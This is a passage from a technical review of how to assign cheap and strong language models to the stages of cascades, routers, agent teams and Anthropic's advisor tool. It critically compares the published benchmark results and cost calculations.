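| Simple mix | 70.5 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 74.3 |
| Routing | 83.3 | 72.7 | 40.5 | 74.9 |
| Cascade with thresholds | 84.5 | 69.8 | 38.5 | 74.8 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 74.4 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

The quality estimates matter more than the choice of method. With bad estimates, the threshold cascade did worse than the simple mix. On classification, where the estimates came from the probabilities that models assigned to their own words, all four methods were within 1.3 points of each other.

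Dekoninck and colleagues achieved the large gain on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, by using the benchmark's own tests to decide whether to accept each fix. This gave them perfect information, as in the self-correction studies that used correct answers to decide when to stop. They argue, reasonably, that developers can often write a test for a bug more easily than they can fix it. But such a test would sometimes be wrong, so 54.1 is probably an upper limit for this set of models.

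### How cascades do with newer models

Bouchard tested cascades on five benchmarks with eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-4o and the newer MiniMax-M2.7. For each budget, he chose the best models and thresholds on one set of queries and measured accuracy on another. Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score.

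Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used three models without checking whether two would do as well. In simulations with very accurate scores, more models did help on four of the five benchmarks, but not when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

Bouchard also compared ways of producing the score. One imitated FrugalGPT, using a simpler classifier to predict whether the cheaper model's answer was right. It gained less on all five benchmarks than an untrained score based on the model's word probabilities. The second column shows the gains from using the same kind of input to predict how much the next model would improve on the current one. Gains are in percentage points over the best single model.

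| Benchmark | Trained to predict correctness | Trained to predict improvement | Average word-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.33 | 2.30 | 3.93 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.27 | 7.20 | 5.72 |
| MATH | 2.13 | 3.46 | 2.80 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.18 | 7.60 | 8.22 |
| LiveCodeBench | 4.65 | 7.32 | 7.01 |

Predicting improvement worked better than predicting correctness on four of the five benchmarks. This makes sense, because a wrong answer is only worth escalating if the next model is likely to get it right. Bouchard left out self-checks like AutoMix's and scores from judge models because they need extra calls, so his results don't show whether AutoMix would still perform better.

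Reported savings can also look too large if they leave out the cost of the judge. *Smart Model Routing* notes that one method's reported 60% saving doesn't appear to include the cost of the model that selected its answers.

Results also vary between developers' models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) built cascades for marking students' work from pairs of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Compared with using the large model every time, the Claude cascade cost 76% less, the GPT cascade 49% less and the Gemini cascade 81% less. The Gemini cascade lost some accuracy, because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The study chose its thresholds on the same data it used to measure the savings, although a cross-validation check suggested that this made little difference.

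### What to do with the cheap draft

FrugalGPT and AutoMix discard the weaker model's answer when they escalate a question, so the stronger model starts from scratch. A cascade could instead pass that answer on as a draft to revise. The earlier evidence that weak drafts can mislead a strong reviser is even more relevant here, because the test escalates the drafts most likely to be wrong. In the made-up example, 30% of all the weaker model's answers are wrong, compared with 77% of the escalated ones.

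The 77% figure falls between the two break-even points that Gong and colleagues calculated, so whether it justifies discarding the drafts depends on the task. Passing the draft on makes more sense if it contains work that the stronger model would otherwise have to repeat, such as a long search for sources. If the cheap model has already edited files, the stronger model can't simply ignore those edits.

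*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) proposes a third option, in which the strong model supplies only a hint and the cheap model writes the answer. It objects that in ordinary cascades, small models often fail on complex tasks, and each failure triggers a full answer from the large model. Anthropic's advisor tool, described below, also keeps the cheaper model in charge of the work.

### Choosing a model at every step

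An agent may call a model dozens of times on one task, and each output becomes part of the input to later calls. A subtle error by a weak model can mislead a strong model several steps later. A weak model may also need many more steps than a strong one, so the formula c₁ + q·c₂ no longer applies.

In *PROGROUTER*, Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026) measured the GPU energy that agents used on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. An agent that used only the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model consumed 14,308 joules per task and solved 64.5% of the problems. With the 35B model, it consumed 4,804 joules per task and solved 93.9%. The small model failed so often that its retries used more energy than the large model's calls.

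ProgRouter tries to predict how much each available model would advance the task. After every step, it gives the work a progress score g between 0 and 1, based on the subtasks completed, recent improvement and other signs. A predictor then estimates the gain in progress, ŷ, from using each model next. ProgRouter picks the model with the highest value of

V·(1 − g)·ŷ − penalties for time and energy

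where V sets the importance of progress. The factor 1 − g makes the same predicted gain count four times as much when g is 0.2 as when it is 0.8, so an expensive model is easier to justify early in a task. The penalties grow as the task uses up its budget or if earlier tasks overspent. ProgRouter needs no training data in advance, because it sometimes picks a model at random and learns from the result.

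The table compares ProgRouter with the most accurate single model tested on each benchmark. Energy is in joules per task.

| Benchmark | Energy budget | ProgRouter | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus (code) | 4,800 | 93.0%, 4,796 J | 97.1%, 5,443 J |
| MBPP (code) | 4,500 | 79.4%, 3,376 J | 93.9%, 4,804 J |
| MATH-500 | 7,000 | 84.3%, 6,112 J | 92.2%, 26,276 J |
| ASQA (answers with sources) | 19,000 | 92.1%, 18,373 J | 92.3%, 21,887 J |

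Li and colleagues conclude that always using a large model isn't viable, but that conclusion depends on the budgets they set. On HumanEval Plus, the 35B Qwen model scored 4.1 points higher than ProgRouter and used 13% more energy. Many designers would prefer that, and a slightly higher budget would have allowed it. The case for ProgRouter is much stronger on MATH-500, where the best single model used more than four times as much energy.

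The evidence for ProgRouter's decision rule is also thin. On HumanEval Plus, ProgRouter beat the next-best router within the budget by 2.1 points, which is three or four of the benchmark's 164 problems. Replacing its predictor lowered the score by four points. Li and colleagues ran the tasks in one random order and counted only the results after a learning period, so the figures exclude the early random choices.

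*AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) uses a simpler rule, trained in advance. Before each step, a small classifier picks one of four price tiers, from GPT-4o down to Llama-3-8B, based on the type of step (such as planning, retrieving or formatting), how much reasoning it seems to need, its tools, its output format and how full the context is.

To make the training data, Paul and Nandy ran 50,000 agent steps with a model from each tier. They labelled each step with the cheapest tier whose output came within 2% of the top tier's quality. Earlier steps had used the cheapest adequate models, so the labels account for the imperfect text that a mixed system passes on. But they don't account for harm to later steps, because an output within 2% of the best could still contain an error that spoils the final answer. Training penalises the classifier more for choosing too weak a tier, which makes it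 favour stronger models when its prediction is uncertain.

On 2,400 new tasks, AgentRouter cost 71.8% less than using GPT-4o for every step and kept 97.3% of the quality. FrugalGPT, applied to each step separately, saved 44.1% and kept 96.8%, while RouteLLM saved 31.4% and kept 94.2%. But AgentRouter was trained on steps from the same four kinds of task, whereas RouteLLM was trained on votes on chat answers and could choose only between the top and bottom tiers. The comparison doesn't show how much of AgentRouter's advantage comes from its design.

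The quality figure also depended on the benchmark's correct answers. In the experiment, the system used them to decide whether a finished task fell below the quality limit, and if it did, reran the failed steps with GPT-4o. It reran steps in fewer than 4% of tasks, but the total reported quality loss is only 2.7%. In real use, a judge model would have to detect these failures and would miss some.

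The results for AgentRouter and ProgRouter come from their developers. An independent team could test AgentRouter with current models, an unfamiliar agent framework and no access to the correct answers. When Paul and Nandy themselves tried one unfamiliar framework, the saving fell to 58%. AgentRouter also requires the sequence of steps to be known or estimated in advance, which rules out agents that choose their steps as they go.

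The type of step was the classifier's most useful feature. Removing it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 12.3 points, compared with 7.1 for the next most useful feature. A designer usually knows each step's type when building the system, so a fixed rule, such as using a strong model for planning and a cheap one for formatting, might achieve much of the saving without a router. Paul and Nandy didn't include such a rule in their comparisons.

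## How can the best assignment of models to stages be found within a budget?

A designer with a budget needs to know how much a stronger model at each stage improves the result and what each upgrade costs. The designer then has to search among the combinations of models that the budget allows.

### What each upgrade costs

Suppose a task description is 1,000 tokens long, the draft and the revision are 2,000 each, and the critique is 500. Each call takes all the earlier text as input. A strong model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and a weak one costs half as much. With the strong model, the draft costs $0.044, the critique $0.022 and the revision $0.054.

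The second column of the table adds 4,000 thinking tokens to every call, at the output price.

| Pipeline | Cost without thinking | Cost with 4,000 thinking tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| One strong draft, no revision | $0.044 | $0.124 |
| All weak | $0.060 | $0.180 |
| Strong critic only | $0.071 | $0.231 |
| Strong drafter only | $0.082 | $0.242 |
| Strong reviser only | $0.087 | $0.247 |
| All strong | $0.120 | $0.360 |

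Without thinking tokens, a strong critic adds 1.1 cents to the cost of the all-weak pipeline, and a strong reviser adds 2.7 cents. The reviser's upgrade therefore has to improve the output about 2.5 times as much to be equally good value. With thinking tokens, the two upgrades cost 5.1 and 6.7 cents, so most of the critic's relative price advantage disappears.

One strong draft costs $0.044, while the three calls of the all-weak pipeline cost $0.120 divided by the ratio of the strong model's price to the weak model's. The all-weak pipeline is therefore cheaper only when the strong model costs more than about 2.7 times as much as the weak one (0.120/0.044).

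Real price ratios fall on both sides of that line. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, list April 2026 prices per million input and output tokens of $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and $0.40 and $1.60 for MiniMax-M2.7. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, lists Claude Sonnet 4 at $3 and $15. At those prices, one Opus draft costs $0.055, three Sonnet calls cost $0.090 and three MiniMax calls cost $0.010. When choosing between the two Anthropic models at these prices, it makes sense to check first whether a single call to the better one is enough. Prices change often, so the calculation needs to be redone with current ones.

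### How many assignments are there?

With k models and n stages, there are kⁿ possible assignments. For three stages, two models give eight assignments and ten models give 1,000. If each of the ten models has three reasoning-effort settings, there are 27,000.

There are only eight assignments, so a designer can test them all. At the example prices without thinking tokens, the average pipeline costs $0.090 per query, so running all eight on 100 questions costs $72. If a strong reviser with a weak drafter and critic does as well as the all-strong pipeline in the test, the designer can use it to save 3.3 cents per query and recover the cost of the test after about 2,200 queries.

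Testing 1,000 assignments is much harder. Reusing drafts and critiques across assignments helps a little, since each question then needs ten drafts, 100 critiques and 1,000 revisions, or 1,110 calls instead of 3,000. But nine tenths of those calls are revisions, which are the most expensive kind.

A search can also pick a pipeline that scored well by chance. On 100 questions, the score of a pipeline that is right half the time has a standard error of five percentage points, so the best score among 1,000 pipelines is probably inflated by luck. Whatever the search method, the designer should score the final choice on questions that the search didn't use.

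### Improving one stage at a time

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, avoid testing every assignment by changing one stage at a time. Their method, LLMSelector, needs a set of training questions with known answers. It works as follows:

1. Start with a random assignment.
2. Pick a stage. For each training question, run the pipeline once with each available model in that stage, leaving the other stages alone.
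3. Score how well the stage did in each run, and keep the best model for that question.
4. Take the assignment that is now most common across the questions.
5. Move to the next stage, and stop when a full round of stages changes nothing or the search budget runs out.

With ten models and three stages, one round takes 30 runs per question instead of 1,000.

The score in step 3 comes partly from another language model, the diagnoser. It reads the question, the output of every stage and the correct answer, and judges whether the stage contributed to a wrong final answer. The stage's score is

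diagnoser's verdict + γ × (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not)

where γ sets how much the final answer counts.

A synthetic task shows why a separate score for each stage can help. The first stage finds one entry in a table of 200, and the second solves it. Every entry has the form "What is X + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the comparison right but often picked the wrong entry. No model scored above 30% when used for both stages, but using Claude for the first and Gemini for the second scored 100%.

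A search guided only by final-answer accuracy got stuck on GPT-4o mini for both stages, because changing the model in just one stage didn't raise accuracy. LLMSelector could continue because the diagnoser marked Claude's first-stage output as correct even when the final answer was still wrong. It found the best pair after trying 10 of the 25 possible assignments, though that count leaves out the diagnoser's calls. Chen and colleagues built the task for this test, and few real tasks divide so neatly into two skills that different models are good at.

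Their experiments with Self-Refine are closer to ordinary use. They drew on a pool of ten models, all now old. In the LiveCodeBench task, the model predicts a program's output. CommonGenHard is the concept-coverage task described earlier. Here a paragraph counts as correct only if it includes every concept. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Assignment | LiveCodeBench | CommonGenHard |
|---|---|---|
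| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every stage | 89 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B in every stage | 80 | 75 |
| GPT-4o in every stage | 86 | 44 |
| GPT-4o in every stage, optimised prompts | 87 | 71 |
| Assignment found by LLMSelector | 95 | 84 |

LLMSelector's assignments beat the best single model by 6 points on one dataset and 9 on CommonGenHard. The paper reports the CommonGenHard gain as 11%, which doesn't match its scores. Half of each dataset was used for training, which left 100 CommonGenHard questions for testing, so the gain there amounts to about nine questions.

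For LiveCodeBench, the method chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft and revise, and GPT-4o to criticise. In the example Chen and colleagues give, Claude approved its own wrong answer and GPT-4o spotted the error. Since GPT-4o was slightly worse than Claude at the task, the benefit probably came from using a different critic rather than a stronger one.

The comparison includes only complete pipelines, so it doesn't show whether one call to the best model would have done as well. The budget in LLMSelector's algorithm limits only the search, and the result is the most accurate assignment it can find, regardless of what that assignment costs to run. To respect a limit on cost per query, a designer would have to remove assignments that exceed it or subtract a penalty for cost from the score.

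### When changing one stage is not enough

Chen and colleagues prove that LLMSelector finds the best assignment for the training questions after one round of the stages, but only under strong conditions:

- Better work in any stage never makes the final answer worse.
- The ranking of models for a stage is the same whichever models fill the other stages.
- A better model in one stage never makes another stage do worse.
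- Each question has exactly one best assignment.

The last condition is the least realistic. The proof counts answers only as right or wrong, so a unique best assignment means that only one of the 1,000 pipelines answers the question correctly. An easy question that every pipeline gets right violates this condition. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions on rankings and on other stages don't always hold, and they rely on their experiments to show that the method works anyway.

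The paper's LiveCodeBench example casts doubt on the second condition. If models tend to approve their own drafts, the best critic depends on which model wrote the draft.

Large reversals do occur. Jiang and colleagues tested teams in which a planner writes instructions and an executor carries them out with tools. The table shows the percentage of software bugs in SWEBench-Lite that each pair of models fixed.

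| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Claude Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes | GLM-5.1 executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 20.2 | 52.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0 | 65.8 | 54.7 | 68.0 |

MiniMax-M2.7 is the best executor when GPT-5.4 plans and the worst when GLM-5.1 plans. A search that starts with GLM-5.1 in both roles, changes one model at a time and keeps only changes that raise final accuracy would stop at 68.0%, because replacing either the planner or the executor alone lowers accuracy. It would miss the pair that reaches 76.2%.

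The table doesn't strictly disprove the conditions in the proof, because its figures are averages over many bugs and the conditions apply to each question separately. But a designer usually has to pick one assignment for all questions. Nobody has tried LLMSelector on these teams, and its diagnoser might get past 68.0%. A simple precaution is to run the search from several starting points and compare the results on fresh questions.

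### Searching over prompts and models together

On CommonGenHard, optimised prompts raised GPT-4o's score from 44% to 71%, a gain of 27 points, compared with LLMSelector's gain of nine points over the best single model. Huang and colleagues had already found that a clearer drafting prompt improved results on this task more than revision did. A search that keeps the prompts fixed may therefore reject a model that would have performed well with different instructions.

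Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, search over both. Their method, UniMASO, starts every agent on Qwen3.5-9B. An optimiser model reads examples of an agent's work and proposes a new prompt, a new model or both. An evaluator then compares the old and new versions at three points: the agent's own output, the output of the agents that read it, and the final answer. These preferences combine with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 into a score U between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference. The search considers a candidate further only if

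U × (new cost / old cost)^(−0.2) > 0.5

For example, a version with a score of 0.6 passes if it doubles the system's cost (adjusted score 0.52) but not if it triples the cost (0.48). A version that halves the cost can pass with a score as low as 0.44. Of the versions that pass, UniMASO keeps up to two that no other candidate beats on both quality and cost. After each round, a coordinating step reconciles the proposals for different agents, because two changes that work separately may not work together.

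In the main test, three specialist agents worked in parallel and a fourth agent wrote the final answer. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, function calls, programming and multi-step questions. Cost is in millions of tokens, weighted by each model's relative price.

| System | Average score | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent | 66.68 | 31.50 |
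| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, optimised prompt | 68.25 | 30.65 |
| Team of four, all DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.17 | 184.55 |
| Team of four, all DeepSeek-V4-Pro, optimised prompts | 69.79 | 208.28 |
| Team of four, models and prompts chosen by UniMASO | 70.40 | 30.92 |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that UniMASO's mixed team beat the best all-strong team at 85.2% lower cost. But a single strong agent with an optimised prompt costs about as little, so dropping the team would have saved about as much. The more useful comparison is with that single agent, which the mixed team beat by 2.15 points. The mixed team did better on mathematics, science and multi-step questions but worse on function calls and programming.

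Another of their teams, a chain in which one agent answers and a second looks for errors before the two steps repeat, is closer to draft and critique. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role and the original prompts, the chain scored 66.84, compared with 66.68 for a single agent, and cost 4.6 times as much. UniMASO raised the chain's score to 67.89 and cut its cost by 70%, but the single agent with an optimised prompt was still cheaper and more accurate.

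The evidence for searching over prompts and models jointly comes from an ablation. When the researchers optimised the prompts first and chose the models afterwards, the score fell from 70.40 to 66.39 and the cost doubled. They suggest that the prompts had been fitted to the original models and suited the new ones less well. That is plausible, but search results like these can vary a lot between runs. Raising the penalty for cost from 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.0 should have produced cheaper systems, but they cost about 50% more. Because all the runs used the same random seed, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the setting or from chance.

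The researchers also gave the optimiser 50 questions from each test set, without the answers. This probably had little effect. When they chose a system using questions from a different mathematics benchmark, accuracy on the original benchmark fell only from 82.42% to 81.25%.

UniMASO most often assigned Qwen3.5-9B to agents that process or summarise text and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to agents that reason or verify. The agent that writes the final answer is in the first group, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 results on revisers. But the two jobs differ, because a summariser that receives three worked solutions may only have to pick the best one, whereas a reviser has to repair a single draft.

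### Planners, executors and verifiers

Jiang and colleagues tested all 16 pairs of four commercial models as planner and executor in five fields. To find out which role limits a team, they also compared a weak and a strong model in each role. Write a(W,S) for the accuracy of a weak planner with a strong executor, and so on for the other pairs. The value of upgrading the planner is

½[a(S,W) − a(W,W)] + ½[a(S,S) − a(W,S)]

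This is the average of the gain with a weak executor and the gain with a strong one. The formula for the executor has the same form. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, in percentage points for the two upgrades and percent for the rest.

| Field | Both weak | Strong planner | Strong executor | Both strong | Value of planner upgrade | Value of executor upgrade |
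|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 60.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | +29.0 | +3.0 |
| Financial documents | 28.7 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 | −5.7 | +34.3 |
| Software bugs | 28.2 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 47.6 | +20.0 | −0.5 |

On medical records, the hard part is choosing the right query, which the planner does. On financial documents, the executor has to find and use the evidence in long files. On software, a stronger executor lowered accuracy by 8.4 points with the weak planner but raised it by 7.3 points with the strong one. A designer who looked only at the average effect of −0.5 points might never try upgrading both models.

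A stronger planner may be good value even where the executor limits accuracy more, because the planner costs less to run. The executor processes a growing record of tool results at every step, so its median cost across the tested teams was about six times the planner's. On one set of runs with financial documents, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task and the executor processed 239,071.

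The opposite arrangement, an expensive planner with a cheap executor, produced the largest saving. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6% at $0.108 per task, while Opus in both roles scored 80.2% at $1.283 per task. The $0.108 cost depends on the user hosting the Qwen model and keeping it busy with many simultaneous tasks.

Some of the gains from mixing models look larger than they are. The paper's highest figure, for GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax-M2.7 executing on software bugs, is a gain of 44 points over spending the same money on a blend of all-GPT and all-MiniMax teams. The gain over the best single-model team at the same cost is 8 points.

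Jiang and colleagues then added a verifier, which criticises the plan before the executor starts. If the verifier finds a concrete fault, the planner revises the plan, at most twice. This is a draft, critique and revision pipeline applied to the plan. They tested it on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that tests the use of many different tools, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor.

| Planner | Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per task |
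|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | 69.9% | – |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 80.4% | $0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% | $0.050 |

The researchers conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it would have written a better plan than the planner. GPT-5.4 is the better planner here by more than ten points. Scores rose when it checked GLM-5.1's plans and fell when GLM-5.1 checked its plans. The rule doesn't explain why GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points from checking its own plans. The best team also beat GPT-5.4 planning alone by only 3.4 points, and the published uncertainty for GPT-5.4's solo score is ±2.4 points, so that lead could be partly luck.

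The effect of the verifier's strength is better established. With GLM-5.1 planning, replacing a GLM-5.1 verifier with GPT-5.4 raised accuracy by 9.3 points. This gain is larger than Yang and colleagues found on most tasks with a strong reviser. Here the reviser is the weaker planner, which fits the earlier suggestion that a weak reviser benefits more from a good critic.

### Is the first stage the most important?

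Barrak concluded instead that the planner has the most influence. He tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight three-stage pipelines on multiple-choice questions. The planner writes a first answer, the executor is given that answer and writes its own, and the critic gives the final one. In the terms used here, the planner is a drafter and the other two are revisers.

On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Gemini's first answer was wrong in 7.4% of cases, Claude's in 13.4% and GPT-4o's in 40.5%. These rates mostly reflect how good the models are at the questions. The method also attributes an error to the planner whenever the planner's answer is wrong and neither later stage corrects it, although both could have. A rule that attributed each error to the last stage able to fix it would have identified the critic instead.

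Later stages corrected many errors. GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers across two pipelines on AGIEval, but together those pipelines ended with about 84 wrong answers.

Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, partly because Claude repaired 10.0% of answers as executor and Gemini only 1.3%. These figures appear to be shares of all the answers each model reviewed, including the correct ones, so they depend on how many errors the previous model left. In one of its three pipelines, Claude followed GPT-4o, which left many errors to fix, while Gemini followed only Claude and itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Claude is the better reviser.

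The recommended pipeline matched Gemini alone on two of the three benchmarks and scored lower on the third (83.8% against 84.5%). A pipeline with Gemini in all three stages scored about one point higher than Gemini alone on two benchmarks and no higher on the other.

The pipelines seem to help weaker models much more than stronger ones, but the instructions may explain a large part of that. Claude answered 58.2% of the AGIEval questions correctly when working alone and 86.6% as the planner in the first stage. Most of its improvement therefore came before any other model had seen its answer.

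### Why the studies favour different roles

These studies differ on whether to spend on the reviser, the planner, the executor, the verifier or the agents that reason. Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different jobs. Barrak's planner writes a complete answer, while Jiang and colleagues' planner writes instructions for an executor, whose actions can't always be undone by later steps. The reviser in Self-Refine can ignore a bad draft and solve the task again.

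The rest comes from the tasks and the models. A role limits a team only where its job is hard for the model that fills it, so a planner upgrade that adds 29 points on medical records can lower the score on financial documents. Findings about roles are therefore more useful for deciding where to start searching for the best assignment than for deciding to skip the search.

Training can change the best assignment again, because a small model trained for one role may no longer need to be replaced. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train all the agents in a team together, and each agent can use a different model. The usual method rewards every agent by comparing the team's result with the average result, which can go wrong when some agents work more often on tasks that fail.

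Suppose a team succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, calling its search agent once in each success and nine times in the failure. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, the average reward over attempts is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so each of the agent's calls receives +0.33 after a success and −3 after a failure. Half of its calls come from the failed attempt, and their large negative values dominate the training. Feng and colleagues instead use the average and standard deviation over the agent's own calls, which are both 0.5, so each call receives +1 after a success and −1 after a failure.

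With Qwen models, this raised average scores over the usual method by 5.6 points on mathematics and 15.2 points on search tasks. It reportedly also works with mixed teams and lets smaller models handle lower-level decisions. This extends the earlier evidence on trained critics to whole teams. A search over untrained models may therefore miss the cheapest team that training could produce.

### One model in a single conversation

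A mixed pipeline should also have to outperform the simplest alternative, a single agent that plays every role. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that when every agent uses the same model, one agent can play all the roles in turn within a single conversation. The results are identical if each role sees the same text as before and the model always picks its output in the same way. Across benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a single agent performed about as well as the separate agents and cost less.

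The saving comes from the model's cache, which stores its processing of earlier text so that later stages don't have to repeat it. Different models can't share a cache. In the cost example without thinking tokens, the critic and reviser reread 6,500 tokens. If rereading from the cache were free, the cost of the all-strong pipeline would fall from $0.120 to $0.094. The cost of a pipeline where only the reviser is strong would fall only from $0.087 to $0.081, because the reviser would still have to read everything afresh. Using weak models for the first two stages would then save 14% instead of 28%. Providers do charge for cached text, at a lower rate, so the true saving from using weak models is between those two figures.

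A single conversation isn't always equivalent to separate calls, though. In the essay experiment by Pan, He and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 critic that shared its history with the reviser gave inflated scores. A designer may therefore want a critic that sees only the task and the draft, even though it can reuse less of the cache.

The evidence against mixed teams is also thin. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that a single agent matched one automatically designed workflow combining two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper presents this test as a pilot and leaves room for better combinations. UniMASO's mixed team led by 2.15 points at equal cost, and the gaps between planner and executor pairs were larger, which suggests that better combinations exist. But Jiang and colleagues mainly compare their mixed teams with teams that use one model in every role,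 and Chen and colleagues do the same with LLMSelector.

A search for the best assignment should include one strong model working alone as a candidate. For a fair comparison, that model needs the same tools, a prompt developed as carefully as the pipeline's prompts, and the same budget per query, which can go toward thinking tokens or extra attempts.

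## How do deployed systems set the model for each stage?

Anthropic and GitHub both offer coding agents in which one model drafts and revises, and calls a second model for advice. The second model acts as critic, though it often reviews a plan before any draft exists. Anthropic's critic is a Claude model at least as capable as the drafting model, while GitHub's comes from a different developer than the drafting model.

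### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic launched its advisor tool in April 2026 for developers who call its models from their own programs. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the company calls the cheaper model that carries out the task the executor, and the stronger model it consults the advisor. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a consultation has four steps:

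1. The executor decides that it needs help and calls the tool. It can't ask a specific question, because nothing it writes in the call reaches the advisor.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole transcript: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in this turn.
3. The advisor thinks and writes its advice. It has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test. The server discards the thinking and passes on only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens.
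4. The executor reads the advice and continues the task.

In Anthropic's example, a user wants a Go program in which several workers share a queue of jobs and shut down cleanly. The executor consults the advisor before writing any code. The advisor's reply identifies the jobs still running at shutdown as the tricky part and recommends closing the queue, then waiting for the workers to finish. The executor then writes the program.

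The arrangement resembles a cascade, but the strong model gives guidance instead of an answer, and the executor decides when to escalate. Anthropic found that executors tend to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. A stricter prompt, which required Claude Haiku 4.5 to call the advisor before its first change to a file, raised the model's pass rate on an internal coding benchmark by about 7.5 percentage points, but a very similar prompt lowered accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark by about 4 points.

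Consulting the advisor too early can also lower pass rates. A short reminder to consult it, given before the executor's second step, raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the executor normally first consulted the advisor at the seventh step or later, the reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic's explanation is that the advisor had little information so early, and that the early call could replace a better-timed one.

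### Permitted pairs, limits and billing

The newest documentation at hand, a Chinese edition of the same page titled *顧問工具*, requires an advisor at least as capable as the executor. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the guide for its coding agent Claude Code, lists the accepted pairs. Sonnet 5 can take advice from Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5 or later, Opus 4.7 or later, or Fable, the tier above Opus. Opus 5.5 can take advice only from Opus 5 or later or from Fable. A model can also advise another copy of itself.

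This rule excludes the arrangement that did well in Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which a large model drafted and revised while a tiny one critiqued. It fits better with Jiang and colleagues' results, in which a weaker verifier lowered a stronger planner's accuracy. The rule also means developers can't use the tool to test whether an advisor weaker than the executor would be good enough.

Developers can limit the number of consultations with a setting called `max_uses`. In the earlier documentation this limit applied to a single request, but in the newest it applies to a whole turn, which may span several requests. Once the executor reaches the limit, further calls return an error and the executor continues without advice. There is no limit by default. There is also no setting for a whole conversation, so a developer who wants a conversation-wide limit has to count the calls and remove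 the tool when they reach it. Claude Code has no setting to limit the calls.

A second setting, `max_tokens`, limits the length of each consultation, including thinking. On a hard reasoning benchmark, advisors without a limit wrote 4,200 to 5,900 tokens on average. With a limit of 2,048, they wrote 630 to 840, and almost no advice was cut short. With the minimum limit of 1,024, about 10% of the advice was cut short. Anthropic detected no loss of quality, but it had only 40 results per setting, so it could easily have missed a real drop of ten points.

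Anthropic bills the advisor's tokens at the advisor's price and reports them in a separate list, `usage.iterations`. The totals at the top of the usage report cover only the executor, so a program that logged only those totals would miss the advisor's cost. In the documentation's sample report, the executor writes 531 tokens and the advisor 1,612. At August 2026 prices for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the advisor would account for about five sixths of that request's cost.

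The advisor also rereads the transcript at each consultation. Output is the advisor's largest cost, as Anthropic describes it, only when the transcript is short. At Opus 5's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a typical 1,600-token response costs 4 cents, the same as reading 8,000 tokens. Transcripts of long coding sessions are far longer than that. Developers can turn on caching to reduce the price of rereading, but storing the text costs extra, and Anthropic puts the break-even point at about three consultations. In Claude Code, the advisor rereads the whole transcript each time without a cache.

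### How much does the advisor help?

Anthropic reports that an Opus 4.6 advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 2.7 points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. The benchmark has 300 software problems in nine programming languages. AI Beat (2026) gives the scores as 72.1% without the advisor and 74.8% with it, a difference of about eight problems.

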